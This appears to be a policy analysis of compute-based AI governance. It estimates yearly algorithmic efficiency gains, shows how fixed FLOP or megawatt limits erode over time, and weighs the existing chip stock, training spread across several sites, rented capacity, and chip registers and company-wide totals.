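The physical compute of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Algorithmic efficiency compares current methods with those of a reference year. If a developer can match a 2025 model with a third of the FLOP used to train that model, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods.

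The comparison works only if the older methods could have reached the same result with enough computation. Better algorithms can also make new capabilities possible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). No amount of computation with the older methods would produce those capabilities.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from a model's architecture, the way it arranges its calculations. After 2017, developers replaced LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, with Transformers, which process a whole passage at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach modest performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

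Training methods also improve. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. A smaller model trained on more text performed better with the same number of FLOP.

Developers also improve the training data by removing duplicates and poor text and by generating artificial examples of the tasks they care about. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

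In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation therefore makes it possible to copy a capability with little compute, but only after someone has trained the larger model.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. On some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Part of that improvement comes from extra computation when the model is used, which a limit on training FLOP does not cover.

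### Estimates of the yearly gain

The usual baseline is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results showing how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

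This method can fail to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, because the two tended to arrive together. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain about tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues studied the same period by experiment. They removed innovations from a small modern Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, these innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Adding others from the literature brought the total reduction for small models to less than 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that they attribute to the earlier study.

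Most of the difference appears only in large training runs, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300. Epoch AI converts the results to a gain of 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth as much.

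If this is right, part of the yearly gain comes from building larger clusters, and a cap on hardware would stop that part. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the experiments, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. A developer under a cap could still improve its data, so it would probably progress faster than that.

Studies of newer models find much faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, gives a main estimate of sixfold a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's treaty draft, fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. The trend implies efficiency gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after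 the first stage of training.

Trend lines like this are based on few models, and a line drawn through only two can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 240 million. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's article, now guesses that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess also covers later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out.

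The price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen faster than most estimates of the decline in compute needed to train it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

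The 13-fold figure is a poor guide to how fast a limit on training hardware weakens, because it also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. A developer can even lower the price of using a model by using more compute to train it, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year, after removing the effect of hardware and including only open models, where competition keeps profit margins low.

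Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines that price estimate with three estimates from training and arrives at an efficiency gain of 2.5-fold a year. He gives the price estimate half the weight because he wants to know how efficiently finished models run. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that prices adjusted for quality fell only about twofold a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce much more text for each task.

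| Source | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to test results, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2-fold | – |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical fit across many tests | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
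| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Line through the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (author's overall guess) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment from the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
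| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a test score | 13-fold | 4.7 to 75, by age of the score |
| Zhu | Prices adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | – |

Several of these estimates are close to threefold, but they measure different things, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating their agreement as evidence of one steady trend. Threefold is still a reasonable middle figure for a developer under a hardware limit. Anyone drafting such a limit should also test it against gains of 1.6-fold and tenfold.

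### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Suppose that a certain level of performance takes 10^24 FLOP of training today, the point at which MIRI's draft would ban a run. If efficiency triples every year, the time until 10^22 FLOP is enough is:

log(10^24 ÷ 10^22) ÷ log(3) = 2 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 4.2 years

If a ban at 10^24 FLOP took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, its threshold could be a hundred times too high on the first day. By then, 16 H100s could do in about 15 days what takes them four years now.

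A limit in megawatts weakens faster, because chips also do about 1.4 times more computing per watt each year:

- Effective compute per year: 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times as much
- After two years: 4.2^2 ≈ 18 times as much
- After five years: 4.2^5 ≈ 1,300 times as much

The table repeats both calculations at the lower and higher rates.

| | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
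| Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| Effective compute under a fixed megawatt limit, after two years | 5 times | 18 times | 196 times |
| The same, after five years | 56 times | 1,300 times | 540,000 times |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. It would require algorithmic gains to continue for five more years at a site whose power cannot grow, and past gains may have come partly from larger training runs. But even at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, a megawatt limit allows 56 times as much effective compute after five years. Better chips contribute a factor of about five (1.4^5), and better algorithms a factor of about ten.

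### More developers catch up while the largest move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who benefits when training gets cheaper. In their model, a developer's investment *i* buys a number of operations, which produce a certain performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ is how much performance those operations yield. As both improve over time, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, so developers who could already afford the best models can train even better ones (the performance effect).

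Suppose a large company has 100 times as much compute as a small one, and efficiency triples every year. After 4.2 years the small company has as much effective compute as the large one had at the start. But the large company's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so it still has 100 times as much.

The access effect weakens rules that try to keep a particular capability out of most people's hands. These include MIRI's limits on training FLOP and on small clusters, and export controls meant to stop a rival from building a model that can, for example, find software vulnerabilities. Such rules fail when the capability needs less hardware than they allow.

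The performance effect weakens caps on the largest developers. A megawatt limit, a ban on new data centers and a cap on chip production all leave existing hardware running. Its owners can keep training better models on it with more efficient algorithms, so the most capable models can continue to improve even if everyone obeys the rule.

Both effects weaken a register of large sites less, because the register doesn't depend on how capable a model can be trained with a given number of chips. The access effect still makes it less complete, as clusters too small to require registration become able to train important models.

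Evidence from recent language models suggests that hardware matters more to the leading developers than to those behind them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it helped developers match older models with less compute. This suggests that the access effect threatens hardware rules more than the performance effect does. But developers could keep adding hardware during the period studied, and a cap would give them more reason to look for efficiency gains.

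The same study finds that developers can differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability, so a single FLOP threshold would affect them very differently. If the least efficient developer needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a dangerous model, the most efficient might need only 10^24.

Capabilities spread even faster among people who only want to run a model. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Training those models usually required a large cluster, so a limit on training hardware could stop new ones from appearing, but it could not remove the ones people have already downloaded.

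The leaders' advantage in compute also does not always give them an advantage in performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Once performance is close to its ceiling, the leader can hardly improve and others catch up. A lead may also offer little protection against some dangers. If a model is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, another company's much better model does not make it harmless, unless the better model can produce a defense.

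### Lowering the threshold over time

Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need that threshold to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after 4.2 years.

Lowering a hardware limit to offset efficiency gains requires little more than a new number at sites that inspectors already monitor. But Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that more efficient training also brings dangerous models within reach of clusters that nobody monitors. To keep its original effect, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years if efficiency triples every year, or after almost six years if it grows 1.6-fold a year. Inspectors would already struggle to find clusters of 16, let alone single chips. Barnett expects limits on compute to become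 unworkable if one consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Officials would also have to know how fast to lower the limit. After four years, a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP should stand at 1.5 × 10^23 if efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, but at 10^20, about 1,500 times lower, if it grew tenfold a year. Estimates of the rate come from models that developers have already trained, so by the time officials have good evidence that the limit is too high, somebody may have trained the model it was meant to prevent.

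### Governing the largest developers

Governments can instead apply the strictest rules to whoever has the most compute, however much that is. Pilz and colleagues favor this because new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest developers. Regulators could require those developers to test their models and report the results. These developers could also use their lead to prepare defenses, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

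A threshold that rises with the leaders works with the performance effect instead of against it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* suggests that staying in the lead requires ever more compute, which supports the assumption behind such a threshold.

But Pilz and colleagues claim only that it addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". How long depends on how far other developers are behind the leader. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or after two years if it grows tenfold each year. If the leader publishes its model's weights, the delay disappears. A very efficient developer could also reach a dangerous capability first while staying below the threshold.

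Defenders may not be able to use the delay well either. Software companies can distribute a fix in days, but Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. They advise governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of capabilities that favor attackers, which brings back the problem of a fixed limit.

### Restricting research

If governments could stop algorithms from improving, a fixed limit on hardware would remain as effective as when it was set. Barnett thinks holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

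Barnett acknowledges that such restrictions may be hard to verify. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably also keep them out of its classified research, and even an honest state would struggle to prove that it had no secret program. Verification is somewhat easier because few people can advance the leading models, and others might notice if a government recruited many of them.

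A ban on algorithm research might also cover too little. If most gains come from better data, governments would have to regulate the companies that collect, filter and generate it. That industry is already large. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Much of this work also makes permitted models more accurate and cheaper to run, so a ban would slow those improvements even if every country obeyed it.

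Tracking researchers, as MIRI's draft would, also becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli models what happens if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed while AI systems improve the software they run on. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI systems take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the systems doing the research. His central estimate is that each doubling of effort raises efficiency 2.1-fold, barely enough to meet the second condition. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too poor to support one.

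His model leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas, which a hardware limit would make scarce. OpenAI's Alex Paino has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If a hardware cap kept researchers from testing at large scale, it would slow algorithmic progress too. This is probably the best reason to expect a capped developer to progress more slowly than past trends suggest, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

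### Accepting that the limit only buys time

Governments could also accept that the limit will weaken and use the delay it provides. The length of the delay depends on how fast developers would have added hardware without it. Suppose the compute for the largest training runs would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year, efficiency triples every year, and a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest run:

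- Without a limit: 5 × 3 = 15-fold growth a year, so developers reach it in 2.6 years
- With a fixed megawatt limit: 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold growth a year, so they reach it in 4.8 years

The limit creates a delay of a little over two years. The delay is more than five years if efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, and about ten months if it grows tenfold a year. Ten months is less than the 12 months that the deciding body took in the earlier examples of warning time. These figures assume that the largest runs are already at the limit when it takes effect and that the limit does not slow research.

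A hardware limit helps less when algorithms improve faster, which is when governments would most want the extra time. They would also have to lift or replace the limit without knowing how much delay remained. If they lifted it, developers could use several years of algorithmic improvements on new hardware as soon as they built it, and capabilities might then grow faster than they would have without the limit. A government that plans to use the delay for safety research or inspections therefore has to finish that work while the limit still holds.

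## Existing chips and training across several sites

A limit on new hardware does not remove the chips that companies have already installed. Capacity changes over a year like this:

**capacity next year = capacity today + deliveries − retirements**

Long lead times for fabs, turbines and grid connections delay only new chips and power capacity. How much a rule based on lead times can achieve therefore depends on how many chips already exist, how long they last, and whether chips at different sites can train one model together.

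### The installed stock

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that customers had received about 15 million H100-equivalents over the previous several years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of that year at about 20 million. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. These figures are based mostly on chipmakers' revenue and prices. For most of its sales estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a 90 percent range of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

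The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise from about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, bringing the total stock to a little over 50 million. This extrapolation fits the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over one year that Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than the total for all AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data for 2022 and 2023, about 1.6 million.

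### How long chips stay useful

It is uncertain how long AI chips last. *AI Chip Sales* says only that the hardware generally lasts several years, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but this makes little difference while sales grow this fast, since chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only 8 percent of the 20 million.

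A chip can also lose its importance long before it breaks. Epoch AI finds that older Nvidia generations tend to provide less than half of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips about four years after their introduction. They lose their share because newer chips arrive, so if deliveries stopped, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. Events in 2026 also suggest that older chips remain valuable. Chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in the early months of the year, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2.

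Most of the stock would also be fairly new when a stop began. If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, about 60 percent of the stock would date from that year, by the extrapolation above. If every chip failed exactly four years after its sale, more than half the stock would still be working three years after the stop, and none would be working a year later. In practice, chips would fail more gradually.

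### What the stock could train without new deliveries

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. The site had about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI. If all deliveries stopped today, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do the following:

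- Capacity needed for one run in a month: 370,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 16,000 H100-equivalents
- Runs per month: 20 million ÷ 16,000 = 1,250
- Runs per year: 1,250 × 12 = 15,000

The calculation leaves out everything sold in 2026. Including those sales might raise the result to about 40,000. The calculation also assumes that all the older chips are installed and still work, that they are in large enough clusters, and that they train with 16-bit numbers as efficiently as Lee assumes for Atlanta.

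It also assumes that every chip is used for training and none for serving users, which is its least realistic assumption. OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a tenth of the world's stock of chips could complete 1,500 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a year.

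Grok 4 is a better test than GPT-4 because it is newer, and its training took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At half its peak 16-bit speed, the stock of 20 million could perform about 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for 620 training runs of that size, and a tenth of the stock could do 62.

If a developer instead put that tenth into a single run for a whole year, the run would be 62 times as large as Grok 4's. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in early 2028, about two and a half years after Grok 4. Stopping all chip deliveries might therefore not limit the largest training run until then.

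Developers have rarely had reason to train one model for a year. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. This is partly because better chips will soon be available, which would no longer be true if deliveries stopped. The harder problem is that the developer would have to train across several sites, because a tenth of the stock is 2 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site has.

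### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each group calculates how every weight should change, and the groups average their results before the next step. This keeps the copies identical, but the groups have to exchange a very large set of numbers at every step.

If a model has 12 billion weights and the change to each weight takes 2 bytes, one full set of changes is 24 billion bytes, or 192 billion bits. A link between sites that carries 4 billion bits a second needs 48 seconds to send it. If the calculation for one step takes 5 seconds, the chips work for 5 seconds out of every 53 and wait for the other 48. Links inside a data center are much faster, so the wait there is short.

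DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, has the groups exchange updates far less often. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point.
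4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and begin again.

In the example, an exchange after every 100 steps would add 48 seconds to 500 seconds of calculation. The chips would then work about 91 percent of the time, up from 9 percent.

Training quality can still suffer because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of their changes may be worse than what they would have learned together. With up to eight copies, DiLoCo has matched ordinary training at predicting text, but there is much less research on how such models perform on practical tests, especially after further training. Other versions relax the exchange even more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) finds that letting the copies disagree slightly keeps chips much busier but risks making training less stable.

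### The largest demonstrations

Published tests of training across several sites have grown quickly but are still small compared with commercial training runs. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes the original DiLoCo experiments and a later system called Photon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the results of a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo.

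| Test | Weights in the model | Hardware and links |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 60 million to 400 million | One small cluster, up to eight A100 chips |
| Photon | 125 million to 7 billion | Up to five sites on different continents, each with one or two H100s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions, links of 2 to 5 billion bits a second |

Decoupled DiLoCo used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and, on standard language tests, matched the quality of training in a single data center. A failure at one site delayed the shared update but did not stop the run. Sites could also use different generations of chips, which matters as the existing stock of chips ages.

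If the 12-billion-weight model was trained on about 20 pieces of text per weight, a common ratio, its training used roughly 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Grok 4 used almost 30,000 times as much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models can be trained over slow links, but weak evidence about the largest models.

Companies have already trained much larger models on more than one cluster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples. But clusters can be close together, and a large company can pay for much faster links than those in the Decoupled DiLoCo test. These examples show that a leading training run can be split between clusters, but they don't show that it can use ordinary internet connections between distant sites.

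### What a limit at one site still does

Suppose a rule caps every site at 100 megawatts, and a developer has five sites of that size. If training across them wastes 10 percent of the computing time, they do the work of one 450-megawatt site. The cap makes the run more expensive and harder to manage, but it does not limit the run's total size. A threshold in total training FLOP still applies, because the operations at all sites count toward it.

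Site limits can also miss a major developer that has not tried to avoid them. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, more than any other developer except OpenAI. The largest Google site in Epoch AI's data at that time had about 210,000. A rule for sites above 300,000 would have covered New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta but none of Google's sites in that database. The 13 large US sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025 held about 15 percent of all capacity delivered.

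Power shortages give companies a commercial reason to spread training across more sites. A site rule is still useful for finding and inspecting large data centers, but its threshold must be well below the size of the training runs that worry governments. The cluster threshold in the 2023 US order applied to a single data center, so a run that used two could have involved nearly twice the threshold without triggering the reporting requirement at either site.

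### Rented chips and the move between training and inference

Regulators also learn little from site records about who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents without building or importing anything. An inspector would have seen no change in the building or its power use. Renting chips that are already running takes almost no lead time, so monitoring construction gives regulators no warning of it.

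When a company rents chips in another country, it is also unclear which country's limit should apply. At OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati company G42 owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI expects the site to have 2 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The site's chips would count toward a national cap for the Emirates if chips were assigned by location or owner, but toward one for the United States if they were assigned by user.

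Customs records have the same weakness. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese share excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a gap that the US rule of November 2026 addresses.

A company can also switch its own chips from inference to training. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its inference capacity to training at the end of 2025, it would have added about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five GPT-4-sized runs a month. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so a company that takes chips away from its users gives up revenue. A government that wanted a model for military reasons might accept that loss.

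If a rule limits only training, the owner can switch the idle chips to inference and run more copies of existing models. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips help inference, but H100-equivalents do not measure these gains. A cap set in H100-equivalents would therefore let inference capacity keep growing as owners replaced their chips.

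### Chip registers and company-wide totals

Defenders of hardware rules can reply that these are objections to counting by site, and that governments could count by chip or by company instead. A chip register would record the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onward. It would cover chips in small data centers as well as those in gigawatt campuses, however many sites took part in a training run.

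Governments could register new chips at the factories, but they would have to use sales records and inspections to trace chips already sold. A 5 percent error in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave one million unaccounted for.

Suppose a register began in January 2027 and covered only new chips. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would include about 60 percent of all capacity sold to date after one year and 84 percent after two. But if a treaty stopped production on the day the register began, the register would stay empty, so a treaty that limits new chips more strictly depends more on finding existing ones.

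A company-wide total adds up all the capacity that a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips and wherever they are. Epoch AI has estimated such totals from outside for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
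| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These estimates are good enough to identify the companies a rule should cover, but not to enforce a cap. If the cap were 1.5 million, only xAI would be clearly below it, and no company would be clearly above it. A regulator would need the companies' own records, and cloud providers' records to check them against. It could get most of the ownership data from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For chips rented abroad, it would need either the foreign government's cooperation or a condition in the chips' export license.

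Drafters would also have to decide how to assign computing capacity to companies. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Counting those chips as OpenAI's would raise its total by about 25 percent, and perhaps by as much as 50 percent. About half of Google's AI computing capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, in part by running Google's own models for them.

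Rented capacity also needs to be measured over time. A million H100s do as much work in one month as about 83,000 do in a year, so a count on December 31 could miss most of what a company used. Counting chip-hours over the whole year would solve this.

A company-wide total still leaves out developers too small to be on the list, and the five developers in the table used less than half of the world's operating capacity. It would also miss two companies that each stayed below the limit but trained a model together, unless the rule counted all the chips used in each training run.
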